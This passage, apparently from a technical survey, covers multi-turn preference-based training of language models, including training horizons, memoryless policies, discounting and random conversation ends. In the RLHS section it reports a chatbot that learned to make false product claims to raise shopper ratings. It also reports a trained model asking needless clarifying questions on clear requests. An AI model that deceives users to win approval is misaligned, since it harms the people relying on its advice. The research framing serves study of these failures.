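and the equilibrium policy beats this one by an average of 0.5(1 − m). That is positive unless m = 1, which requires the assistant to use one fixed style in both replies. But then a rival can pick the style that beats it and win every time. Every memoryless policy therefore has a positive *optimality gap*, which is the largest expected margin by which any other policy is preferred to it.

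If the assistant gives each style equal probability in both replies, the styles clash two thirds of the time, and a rival that always plays RR wins 83 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The gap is then 0.333, and uneven probabilities reduce it only to 0.328. Telling the assistant which reply it is writing doesn't help, because the best probabilities are the same for both replies.

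This problem arises only when the judge both has circular preferences and dislikes inconsistency. If the judge disliked inconsistency but had no circular preferences, the assistant could always use style R and would need no memory. If the judge had circular preferences but compared the replies one turn at a time and added up the margins, choosing at random on each turn would tie with every rival. When both features are present, the best policy has to choose at random and keep those choices consistent with one another, which requires memory.

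### The gap between SPO's theory and its practice

The theoretical version of SPO, the self-play method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, handles this correctly. It keeps separate action probabilities for every possible history. Its final output is a mixture of all the policies from training. The assistant draws one of these policies at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

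"Always R", "always P" and "always S" are each memoryless. An assistant that picks one of them at random and follows it for the whole conversation plays the equilibrium, with the initial draw acting as its memory. If the developer instead averages the three policies' action probabilities at each turn, the result is the policy that chooses R, P and S with equal probability in both replies, which loses 83 per cent of the time.

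The practical version of SPO drops both features. It trains a policy that acts on the current state alone, using standard algorithms such as PPO, and returns whichever policy from training did best on validation data. Swamy and colleagues also prove that spreading each trajectory's win rate equally over its steps leaves the best policies unchanged, but they acknowledge that this can make a state's value harder to learn.

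Colaço Carr and colleagues object that the switch to memoryless policies is "not justified". They find the same gap in all six earlier lines of pairwise work they review. Some, including those of Chen, Wang and Wu and their colleagues, define the goal for history-dependent policies but don't establish how much a memoryless one would lose. Others, including that of Shani and colleagues, consider only memoryless policies and never compare them with history-dependent ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues do prove that stationary policies suffice in their own setting, but there the judge compares single state-action pairs over the long run.

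One SPO experiment suggests that memoryless policies can do surprisingly well in practice, even without a guarantee. A simulated robot had to earn as much reward as possible over the first three quarters of a run, then keep its reward in the last quarter below a threshold. The task appears to require knowing the time, but the policies had no clock. A policy earning at a steady pace could have collected at most four times the threshold over the whole run. SPO consistently earned more than that, while a method that learned a reward model often struggled to do so. Pardo and colleagues note that observations often contain clues about time, such as the distance a robot has covered, which may explain the result.

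An experiment with circular preferences is less reassuring. A four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and the judge compared its finishing points. Any finishing direction lost to directions slightly further round the circle, so the equilibrium spreads the finishing points evenly in all directions. The robot's finishing points swept out full circles only over the course of training, so it was the average of many successive policies that resembled the equilibrium. This is a weaker result than finding one policy that plays the equilibrium.

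### When the transcript serves as memory

A defender of these methods can reply that a language model's context already contains the history. If the state is the full transcript, even a stationary policy can depend on the whole conversation. The example with three styles is then no longer a problem, because the transcript includes the assistant's first reply in style R, and the assistant can use that style again.

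For most chats this reply is convincing. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes keeping all previous turns in full as the standard behaviour for API requests, and most conversations are far too short to fill the window. But the transcript solves only the problem of the three styles, not that of the clarifying question, which depends on future turns.

The reply also fails once the system removes part of the transcript. According to the same documentation, chat interfaces can use a rolling window, which drops the oldest messages first. If the window has dropped the assistant's first reply, the assistant is again in the same position as the memoryless policy.

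Even an accurate summary can have the same effect. In the example, "The assistant answered the user's first message" would be true, but it omits the style. A summary has to preserve whatever affects the user's next message and whatever affects the judge's comparison of the complete conversations. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the judge may care about a detail that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary.

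Coding agents already lose details in this way. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself without being prompted, but sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important parts. Performance fell when Cognition relied on those notes instead of its own memory systems.

Devoto and colleagues reduced the risk by archiving the original events, so that a model could retrieve anything it had summarised. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive after at least 19 per cent of its summaries, compared with 7 per cent for Kimi and 3 per cent for DeepSeek. The archive preserves the full history, but the policy can use it only if the model recognises that something is missing, and in Cognition's tests the model did not know what it was missing.

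## Training within a fixed cap on length

Developers can't know when a user will leave, but they can decide when training conversations end. They usually stop after one reply. A newer approach is to let the model talk to a simulated user for a few turns and then judge the result. Both methods give the algorithm the known end it needs, but the horizon, or length of the conversation, then reflects the training setup rather than how long people will actually talk to the model.

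### One reply at a time

The simplest method, described in *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), is to treat a recorded conversation up to and including the user's last message as one long prompt, and train the model only on the reply that follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* did this with a public set of multi-turn conversations from Anthropic.

A model trained this way is given the whole history, so it can refer back to what the user said. But its score ignores what the user does next, so a clarifying question looks like a wasted turn. The earlier replies in each training history also come from another model. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including their mistakes, which it was never trained to do. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch *covariate shift*. It can make a model worse in long conversations even if the horizon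 does no harm, so it is a rival explanation for much of the evidence below.

### From two conversations to one update

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* replaces the single reply with a whole conversation of H turns. Its aim, a policy that beats or ties with every other, is the one described earlier. The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeats four steps:

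1. It draws an opening, and the current policy holds two separate conversations from that opening with a simulated user.
2. A preference model reads both finished conversations and gives the probability that each is the better one.
3. A value model estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win from there.
4. Replies that raised this estimate become more probable, and replies that lowered it become less probable.

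The central quantity is Q(x, y). It is the probability that a conversation which has reached state x, and continues with reply y, will beat another conversation by the current policy, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model. The rival conversation starts from the opening and not from x. A reply that rescues a bad conversation therefore scores well only if the result also compares well with conversations that never needed rescuing. In the theory, the new policy is

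π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η Q(x, y))

where μ is the reference model, α is the strength of the penalty, η is the step size, and ∝ means "proportional to".

In the toy problem, suppose H = 4 and the current policy asks at the first turn half the time and otherwise never asks. A conversation with the question is worth 4.5, and one without it is worth 4. Against a random conversation from the same policy, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the one with the question 56 per cent of the time and the one without it 44 per cent. Ignoring the penalty, the update makes asking more likely. If H is 2, asking is worth 0.5 less than not asking, so the percentages swap and the same update rule, which doesn't contain H, makes asking less likely.

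Shani and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium, whereas in SPO only the average of all the policies does. Their upper bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, but it grows as the cube of H once conversations are long. The bound also grows as the probability of the reference model's least likely reply falls, which makes it very loose for replies of several hundred words. Unlike the version in the proof, the one they tested omits the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

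### How much the longer horizon added

In the main test, a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without being told how that student liked to learn. As in the toy problem, the teacher could start at once or find this out first. Google's Gemini wrote the example lessons and supplied the preferences. The teachers were small language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and each training episode had ten turns.

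Shani and colleagues compared MTPO with two kinds of single-turn training. In the first, the judge saw two candidate replies and predicted which would lead to the better lesson. In the second, the software continued the lesson from each reply and the judge compared the finished versions. The two kinds tied almost exactly, whether the researchers trained on a fitted reward or on pairwise preferences, even though the second should have had an advantage because its judge did not have to guess.

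Their explanation is that the simulated continuations go out of date, because they show what the policy would have done at the time of labeling, and training then changes the policy. In the toy problem, a question is labeled as having little value if the old policy ignores the user's answer, and that label stays in the data after the policy has learned to use the answer. This explanation is a conjecture, but it suggests a limit to the remedy of Zhang and colleagues, who also judge a clarifying question by simulating what follows.

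Training on whole conversations did better than either. The table gives the share of lessons that Gemini preferred in two comparisons.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from whole lessons, against reward from single replies | 55% | 82% |
| Best version of MTPO, against reward from whole lessons | 71% | 86% |

Only the first row measures the move from single replies to ten turns. Both methods in the second row train on whole lessons, but MTPO compares pairs while the other fits a reward. The smaller model therefore improved mostly through pairwise learning and gained little from the longer horizon, while the larger model gained a lot from both. No people judged the lessons, and the same Gemini model supplied the training preferences and graded the results.

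A second test used a simulated car dealer whose goal was a high sale price. With preferences learned from data, MTPO reached an average of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for a method that used a fitted reward and 58.4 for one that saw the price directly. MTPO therefore did as well with comparisons as the other method did with the price itself. All three methods trained over the full negotiation, so the test doesn't show how the horizon affects results.

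### Training on the model's own conversations

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, deals with covariate shift and short-sightedness together. It draws a conversation length from one to five turns, and the current policy talks to a simulated user for that long. The software then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write a different reply there, and continues to the same length. A reward model scores both complete conversations. Because they share everything up to the chosen turn, the difference in score is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply was than the other, counting everything that followed up to the cap. REFUEL fits the policy directly to that difference:

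(1/η) [log(π_new(y | s)/π(y | s)) − log(π_new(y′ | s)/π(y′ | s))] ≈ r(τ) − r(τ′)

Here τ and τ′ are the conversations that continue from replies y and y′ in state s. The method needs no separate value model, but returning to an earlier turn requires a simulated user.

The experiments separate the two problems better than most. Gao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each version with the original on 500 test conversations. These are the win rates, averaged over turns one to five, for REFUEL and three versions of the single-turn method it builds on:

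| Source of the history | Training on the last reply only | Training on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Correcting only the covariate shift or only the short horizon added 2.7 points, and correcting both added 5.1, so on average the two problems did about equal harm. But at the fifth turn, covariate shift mattered much more. Training on the last reply scored 48.4 per cent with histories from the dataset and 57.8 per cent with the model's own, and REFUEL added less than a point to the higher score. With 500 conversations, the standard error at a single turn is about 2.2 points, so the small differences may be noise.

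On the opening turn, REFUEL won 55.2 per cent of comparisons, fewer than the 60 per cent won by last-reply training on the dataset. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, started at 70.4 per cent but fell to 55.4 by the fifth turn, behind REFUEL's 58.6. The test stopped at five turns, which was also the cap in training, so it is unknown whether REFUEL would keep its lead on a sixth.

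In another experiment, the user's messages came from recorded conversations and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL won 79.6 per cent of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4 per cent for last-reply training on the model's own histories. This gain can't come from learning to ask clarifying questions, because the scripted user can't answer them. Training across turns must have improved something else, perhaps the consistency between replies.

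### A window that moves with the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put the cap in a different place. They score each reply by simulating at most w further turns and evaluating the conversation up to that point:

score(reply) = E[R(conversation so far, the reply, and up to w further turns)]

The reward R adds a measure of task success to an AI judge's rating of engagement, then subtracts a length penalty of at most 1. The lookahead window moves forward with the conversation, so it always extends the same distance ahead.

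If R were the running total in the toy problem, asking and answering would tie at w = 2, and asking would score higher at w = 3. The assistant would follow that rule at every turn without needing to know how many turns remain, but it would also ask just before the user leaves.

Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Their best version for mathematics reached 16.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for the same model prompted to ask questions. On coding problems, it raised the pass rate from 11 to 13 per cent. The prompted model had no additional training, so the gains combine the effects of training and looking ahead.

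In a further test on document editing, Wu and colleagues varied the window w from 0 (single-turn training) to 3 and kept the components of the score the same. Wider windows generally improved the documents and made the conversations more efficient, and the researchers chose w = 2 as the best balance between these gains and the computation required. Of these chat experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the training horizon. However, a wider window also means that each label is based on more simulated text, and the evaluation used the same kind of simulated user as the training.

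Training a model to look ahead can make it ask too many questions. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. A simulated user with a goal will tolerate a needless question more readily than someone in a hurry.

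The study with real people couldn't show whether early questions make users leave, because the researchers paid the participants and required at least eight turns. The 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant, and those who used CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and finished 10.4 per cent faster than those who used the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns six and nine, while CollabLLM's rose, which is encouraging for a model trained to look only a few turns ahead.

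### Dividing one verdict among many turns

A longer cap includes more consequences but makes it harder to tell which reply caused them. Suppose one reply improves a conversation by 0.5, and each later turn adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. To measure the improvement, a developer generates pairs of conversations that differ at that reply. Bringing the standard error down to the size of the effect takes 72 pairs with nine later turns and 792 pairs with 99. These figures assume a judge who reports exact totals, but a judge who only picks a winner provides less information.

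MTPO's value model is meant to reduce this noise. In the four-turn example, the chance of winning is 50 per cent at the start, rises to 56 per cent after the assistant asks its question, and then stays there. An accurate value model would assign all the credit to the question and none to the informed answers that follow, since the policy would have given those anyway. But the value model has to learn these probabilities from the same late verdicts, so it needs many conversations before it can assign credit well.

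In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) look for a unit of comparison between the single action and the whole run. Their agents carry out subtasks such as taking an apple from a fridge, which requires walking to the fridge, opening the door and picking up the apple. Comparing complete runs doesn't show which subtask went wrong, but comparing single actions is noisy, and opening the door achieves nothing until the agent takes the apple.

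Hierarchical Preference Learning divides an expert's run into groups of actions. From the starting point of each group, an earlier version of the agent produces an alternative group of the same length, so neither group can score higher by having more steps. The software then completes the task several times from the end of each group and uses the average outcome as the group's score. Training starts with pairs of short groups whose scores differ widely and gradually adds longer groups and pairs with closer scores. It also includes comparisons of single steps and of entire runs.

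The researchers report better results than earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. They fix all the labels before training, using completions by the earlier agent, so the labels could go out of date, as Shani and colleagues suspect of those in their own single-turn baseline.

Methods that learn from whole-trajectory feedback aren't always tested on conversations. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues cite multi-turn interaction as a motivation. They combine an existing set of possibly biased comparisons with new ones, but their benchmarks are simulations and image generation.

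### What happens after the judge has decided

When training uses a numerical reward, a developer can correct for a length cap as Pardo and colleagues do, by adding an estimate of the reward the run would have earned after the cutoff. When a judge instead compares two unfinished conversations, there is no reward to add this estimate to, so the judge has to imagine how each conversation would have continued.

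*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a user's guess about later outcomes can reward a chatbot for misleading the user. Its chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the products' features. If the shopper rates the advice at the end of the chat, the rating reflects what the shopper expects of the purchase, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by making false claims. In simulations with this kind of feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One trained model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper required, although neither did.

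Liang and colleagues simulate the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. The simulated product doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so a false claim can't improve it. They trained one model on immediate feedback and another on simulated hindsight, with a language model as the judge in both cases. They then had 200 people rate the advice from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

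| Result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart, so someone judging at that point would have had almost no reason to prefer the honest one.

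The same could happen at any cap, because a reply can look good at turn five if its harm appears only at turn eight. Hindsight moves the cap from the end of the chat to the arrival of the product. The method sums the user's rewards over N later steps, so the developer has to choose an N large enough for the consequences to appear. The shopping task used by Liang and colleagues has one decision and one consequence, and they acknowledge that outcomes which unfold in several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

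A cap also distorts training on the turns before it. When a developer draws training lengths evenly from one to five turns, an average of two turns follow the first. If there is a second turn, an average of only 1.5 follow it, and this average keeps falling until the cap. In WildChat, it rises after the first turn. In the toy problem, a question at the second turn gains only 0.75 with the training lengths, which is less than it loses. An assistant trained on those lengths would learn not to ask at the second turn, even though asking then is worthwhile with real users.

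### Beyond the trained length

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when a user gives a request in pieces. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, including coding, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into a short opening request and several later details. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be until a boy is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

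A simulated user revealed at most one detail per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The exchange ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or when no details remained. For comparison, each model also received the original task in one message and, separately, all the pieces at once as a list. The list tested whether splitting and rewording the task had made it harder.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models performed much worse when the details came gradually than when they came in a single message. The abstract lists an average drop of 39 per cent, but the text describes a fall from about 90 to 65 points, which would be 28 per cent. A model's best conversations were only slightly worse than its best single-message attempts, but the gap between its best and worst results was much larger in conversations.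 The models often gave a full answer too early, guessing the missing details, and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the facts.

An assistant trained as if every reply were the last might well behave like this, because with one turn left, the best it can do is guess and give a complete answer. But an early answer didn't prevent success in this test, since the assistant could try again at each turn. The problem was that it failed to abandon a wrong answer, and covariate shift would explain that at least as well as a short horizon. A model that has only continued other models' conversations has had little practice correcting its own mistakes. Developers may also have had few training conversations in which a request emerges bit by bit.

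Long context is a weaker explanation here because the drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, though it could still matter in much longer ones. Laban and colleagues didn't retrain any model, so their results can't separate these causes. The models they tested, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also more than a year old, and the drop may be a different size in current models.

To isolate the effect of the horizon, a study would have to train the same model with different caps and test it beyond each cap. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did something close to this outside chat. They chained school mathematics problems so that each needed the previous answer, and rewarded a three-billion-parameter model only for the final result. Training began with single problems, then moved through chains of two, three, four and five.

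Before this training, the model solved 83 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 per cent of two-problem chains, but it solved 35 per cent. Further training on single problems raised the rate for chains only to 39 per cent, while adding two-problem chains to the training raised it to 56 per cent. Carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill that training on single problems doesn't teach.

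Training on shorter chains also improved the model's accuracy on longer ones. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7 to 15.6 per cent. Training on chains of up to four raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6 to 9.2 per cent, and adding chains of five to the training raised it by only another 0.6 points. Training within a cap can therefore improve accuracy one step beyond the cap, although the model still failed on most of the longer chains.

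Each increase in length also came with 200 more training steps, so the horizon wasn't the only thing that changed. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because Motwani and colleagues found no improvement on long chains when they used the same amount of computation but mixed all the lengths from the start. The order of training therefore mattered as well as the maximum length. Training only on chains of five didn't help either, because the untrained model earned a reward about once in 28 attempts at that length and so had little to learn from.

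These chains are easier to extend than conversations. The prompt listed every problem in advance, so the model could infer how many steps remained. Each chain had one correct answer, and no user could change the next problem or leave before the end.

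## Replacing the fixed end with a random end or a discount

A cap on the number of turns gives training conversations a fixed last turn that real ones don't have. A developer can instead end each conversation with some fixed probability after every turn. This has the same effect on expected total reward as discounting later turns.

### Why a chance of stopping works like a discount

Suppose every conversation has a first turn. After each turn it continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ. The second turn then takes place with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. A turn that never happens earns nothing, so each turn contributes its expected reward multiplied by the chance that the conversation gets that far:

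E[total] = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

The right-hand side is also the expected discounted return of a conversation that never ends. Every policy therefore has the same value in both problems, so the same policies are optimal.

Adding up the probabilities gives the expected length, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The average is 10 turns at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Individual lengths vary widely. At γ = 0.9, one conversation in ten stops after a single turn, about half end within seven turns, and about one in 24 goes beyond 30.

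The derivation assumes that the chance of stopping is the same after every turn, whatever the assistant and the user have written. Liu and colleagues also justify discounting on the grounds that immediate outcomes usually matter more than distant ones. In that case the conversation continues but its later turns count for less, whereas with a random end, later turns count in full if they happen. The difference doesn't affect expected reward, but it changes what a judge has to read and how to weigh it.

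### The clarifying question without a clock

In the toy problem, an assistant that always answers earns an average total of 1/(1 − γ). One that asks first earns nothing on the first turn and 1.5 on each later turn, for an average total of 1.5γ/(1 − γ). Asking first is better when 1.5γ is greater than 1, so γ must be greater than 2/3, which corresponds to an expected length of more than three turns.

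With a fixed end, the threshold was also three turns, but the right choice changed as the end approached. Here it stays the same, because a user who has already sent five messages will stay, on average, for as many further turns as a user who has just arrived. If asking is worthwhile at the first turn, it is worthwhile whenever the user's wishes become unclear again, and the assistant doesn't need to know how many turns have passed or how many remain. The same reasoning applies to any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions. The rewards the assistant can expect from a given state don't depend on when it reaches that state, so some stationary policy is always optimal.

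The assistant will still waste some questions. At γ = 0.75, a quarter of users leave right after the first turn, so a quarter of opening questions bring no benefit. The assistant could avoid this only if it knew when each user would leave.

A developer who trains with simulated users can easily make this change. REFUEL chooses each conversation's length in advance, but the software can instead draw a random number after each turn to decide whether to stop. The expected number of remaining turns then stays constant.

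### A finite problem inside the discounted model

Some tasks have a deadline, and the discounted model can represent them too. The developer adds the step number to the state and moves the task into the absorbing "finished" state after step H. A stationary policy can then behave differently at each step, because the step is part of the state. This multiplies the number of states by about H.

The discount can still change the best choice. With three turns left in the toy problem, asking and answering are both worth 3 without a discount. With a discount of 0.9, asking is worth 2.57 and answering 2.71. The developer can recover the original problem by dividing the reward at each step by the discount that will apply to it, so the reward on the third turn is divided by 0.81.

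The absorbing state can also represent the random end. After every step, the process moves there with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. This probability can also vary with the conversation, which a single discount factor doesn't allow.

### Comparing runs that stop at random

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki et al., 2024) uses the random end to collect comparisons. The goal is to find the policy with the highest discounted reward, but the judges don't have to discount anything. The software stops each run with probability 1 − γ at every step, and a judge compares the total rewards of two runs, which may have different lengths.

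Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it records which states and actions the current policy reaches, then collects a batch of comparisons between pairs of runs. One run in each pair starts from a state and action that earlier policies have reached and follows one of those policies. The other follows a fixed baseline policy from the usual starting state. The algorithm fits a reward to the judges' verdicts using the Bradley–Terry model. It then improves the policy over T rounds without collecting more comparisons, using the fitted reward plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.

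Because the judges are idle during those T rounds, comparisons make up only a small part of the data. The experiment uses 75,000 comparisons, 2,500 in each of 30 phases. By Du and colleagues' formula, the algorithm also needs about 7.7 million runs when T = 50 and 30 million when T = 200.

The test problem is a finite task within the discounted model. An agent enters one of two corridors, each with five stages. At each stage, one of five actions leads onwards, and it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Any other outcome leads to a side track with tiny rewards. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of one corridor and 0.3 at the end of the other, then enters an absorbing state with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the software stops 41 per cent of runs before the agent can receive the large reward. Even so, Du and colleagues report results close to those of an algorithm that saw the true rewards.

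That is encouraging, but the problem has only 110 combinations of state and action, which makes 75,000 comparisons a generous supply. A run also earns at most 1 in total, so the verdicts never become too predictable to be useful. The theory has to allow for much larger totals, because a run that stops at random has no maximum length. Du and colleagues use the fact that a run exceeds h steps with probability γʰ. It follows that a run exceeds

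ln(1/δ)/(1 − γ)

steps with probability at most δ. If δ is one in a million, this limit is 138 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 1,380 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee includes the reciprocal of the logistic slope at twice the limit, which is around 10¹²⁰ in the first case. So the theorem proves that some finite number of comparisons is enough, but the number is far too large to guide a developer.

Because the runs differ in length, the judges' verdicts can also help determine the constant added to every turn's reward, provided that the judges value the missing turns at zero. But a person who reads a chat that the software cut off just after a clarifying question may instead imagine how it would have continued.

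### Expected totals and win rates

Random stopping and discounting give the same average total reward, but they can give different probabilities for a judge's choice. Those probabilities depend on the difference between the two totals through a logistic function, which flattens large differences, so randomness in the totals changes how often each side wins.

In the toy problem with γ = 0.75, an assistant that asks first has an expected total of 4.5, and one that always answers has 4. The table shows how often a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the assistant that asks.

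| What the judge compares | Asking preferred |
|---|---|
| Discounted totals of two endless conversations | 62% |
| Plain totals, with both conversations stopping at the same random turn | 55% |
| Plain totals, with each conversation stopping at its own random turn | 49% |

In the last row, the assistant with the higher expected total loses slightly more often than it wins. It earns nothing if the user leaves after the question and a lot if the user stays, but a large win counts the same as a small one. A method that seeks the policy with the best win rate, as SPO does, would therefore prefer plain answers under this random end and asking the question under the matching discount.

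Methods that learn a reward can avoid this. Du and colleagues fit the reward to the actual totals in each pair of runs, then choose a policy by its expected reward. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid it without fitting a reward. They ask M judges about the same pair of runs and convert the share of votes p into a difference in reward, which for the Bradley–Terry model is

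σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

They average over many pairs only after this conversion. In the example, this order gives the correct lead of 0.5. Averaging the votes first and then converting the resulting 49 per cent gives −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

The method needs several judges for each pair, because a single vote gives p = 0 or p = 1, and the formula then returns an infinite difference. Zhang and Ying trim extreme vote shares to keep the difference finite. They also assume that the developer knows the function relating rewards to votes, and that every judge follows it. The problem they study has a fixed horizon.

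### A discounted objective with a safety requirement

Liu and colleagues carry this approach over to a discounted problem with no fixed end. Each step has two hidden scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If V_r and V_g are the expected discounted totals of the two, the aim is to

maximise over π V_r(π), subject to V_g(π) ≥ b

where b is the minimum acceptable level of harmlessness. The algorithm gives harmlessness a price λ and maximises V_r + λ(V_g − b). The price rises while the policy falls short of the requirement and drops when the policy has room to spare. Each update has six steps:

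1. The software runs the current policy N times for H steps from every state, and N times from every combination of state and first action.
2. For each combination, M judges compare the run that began with that action to a run in which the policy chose its own first action. They say which was more helpful and which was more harmless.
3. The software collects N more runs from the usual starting states.
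4. M judges decide whether each of these runs is harmless enough on its own.
5. The algorithm converts the vote shares into differences in reward and averages them. This gives an estimate of each action's *advantage*, the gain from taking that action now and then following the policy. The separate harmlessness votes give an estimate of V_g − b.
6. The algorithm makes actions with a higher advantage more probable and adjusts the price.

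The new policy after step 6 is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(η[A_r(s, a) + λA_g(s, a)]/(1 − γ))

where A_r and A_g are the estimated advantages for helpfulness and harmlessness, and η is the step size.

The method lets H change from one update to the next, which Liu and colleagues describe as supporting flexible trajectory lengths. Within an update, every run has H steps, so the method has no procedure for a user who leaves early. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state, which in a chat is a whole transcript.

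They prove that the average shortfall in reward over T updates is at most about

1/√T + L√(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ)

The three terms come from the limited number of updates, the limited number of judges per pair, and cutting each run at H steps. L measures how strongly an error in the vote share affects the estimated reward. The bound on violations of the safety requirement has the same form. Halving the error requires four times as many updates and slightly more than four times as many judges per pair, so at least sixteen times as many judgements, but only a small increase in H.

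Even a small problem requires many judgments. With 10 states and 4 actions, each update needs comparisons for 40 state-action pairs on two questions, plus the separate harmlessness votes. If M = 64 and N = 1, that is 5,184 answers per update.

A second algorithm reduces this load. It shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, runs the old and shifted policies from the same starting state, and asks the judges to compare the results. It then moves the parameters in that direction if the judges prefer the shifted policy, and in the opposite direction if they don't. Researchers call such methods *zeroth-order* because they use only differences in outcomes to estimate which way to move the parameters. One pair of runs per update can be enough, but progress is slower. The first error term becomes d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of states multiplied by the number of actions,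 so halving it takes sixteen times as many updates. The truncation term becomes d^(3/2) times the square root of γ^H/(1 − γ).

Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a randomly generated problem with 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and H = 80. The first algorithm improved quickly and then levelled off. Raising the number of judges, M, from 16 to 64 brought most of the gain, and 256 judges did no better than 64. M had almost no effect on safety violations. The second algorithm converged much more slowly and ended with markedly lower reward when M was 16.

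The judges in this test were simulated and followed the assumed formula exactly. The way the problem was generated also makes planning easy, because every action can lead to every state, usually with probability close to one tenth, so a choice has little influence on where the agent is several steps later. The test has no equivalent of an early question that improves many later turns. H stayed at 80 throughout, so the test also doesn't show what happens with shorter runs.

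### How much a judge has to read

The truncation term comes from the rewards after the cut. Each is at most 1, so their discounted sum is at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ).

| γ | Steps in each run | Largest truncation error | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 45 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,070 | 0.002 | 100 |

Eighty steps are ample at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 they can miss almost half of the total. Keeping the absolute error as small as before takes about 1,070 steps, and judges have to read two runs of that length for every comparison. Keeping the missed fraction of the total the same takes about 840 steps.

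These are worst cases, and a large error doesn't necessarily change a decision. In the toy problem at γ = 0.99, asking first leads by 48.5 in discounted reward. Truncating at 80 steps reduces the measured lead to about 26, but asking first still comes out ahead. Truncation does more harm when the benefit comes late. If a reply improves only the turns after the eightieth, an 80-step comparison measures none of the improvement.

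The full bound is also looser than the short formula, because the proof multiplies the truncation term by another factor. If some policy exceeds the safety requirement by 1, this factor is 860 at γ = 0.9, which raises the term from 0.002 to 1.9 out of a possible 10. For the zeroth-order algorithm, the truncation term in the test is almost 12 before any such factor is applied, which is more than the largest possible total. The algorithm did learn in the test, so it performed much better than the bound guarantees.

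A random end needs less reading. At γ = 0.99, runs that stop at random last 100 steps on average, and their undiscounted totals have the right expected value with no truncation error. But the totals are noisy, so the developer needs many more runs. If every step is worth 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 100, as large as its average.

The two approaches also make different assumptions about the judges. Du and colleagues assume that people add up what they see. Liu and colleagues assume that people compare discounted totals, using the same γ as the developer. At γ = 0.9, a judge would have to give the 23rd step less than a tenth of the weight of the first. A person reading a transcript seems unlikely to do this without instructions. Discounting can reverse which behaviour judges prefer. In the toy problem, answering has the higher discounted total at γ = 0.6 (2.5 to 2.25), but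 asking has the higher plain total over 20 turns (28.5 to 20). If the judges add up plain totals, the algorithm will learn to ask, whatever γ the developer chooses.

### Users who leave at different rates

A single γ requires the chance of leaving to stay the same throughout a conversation. This can fail for a mixture of users even if it holds for each user. Suppose half of users leave with probability 0.8 after each turn and half with probability 0.05. The impatient users tend to leave first, so the average chance of leaving among those who remain falls.

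| Turns already completed | Chance that the next turn is the last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% |
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5.0% |

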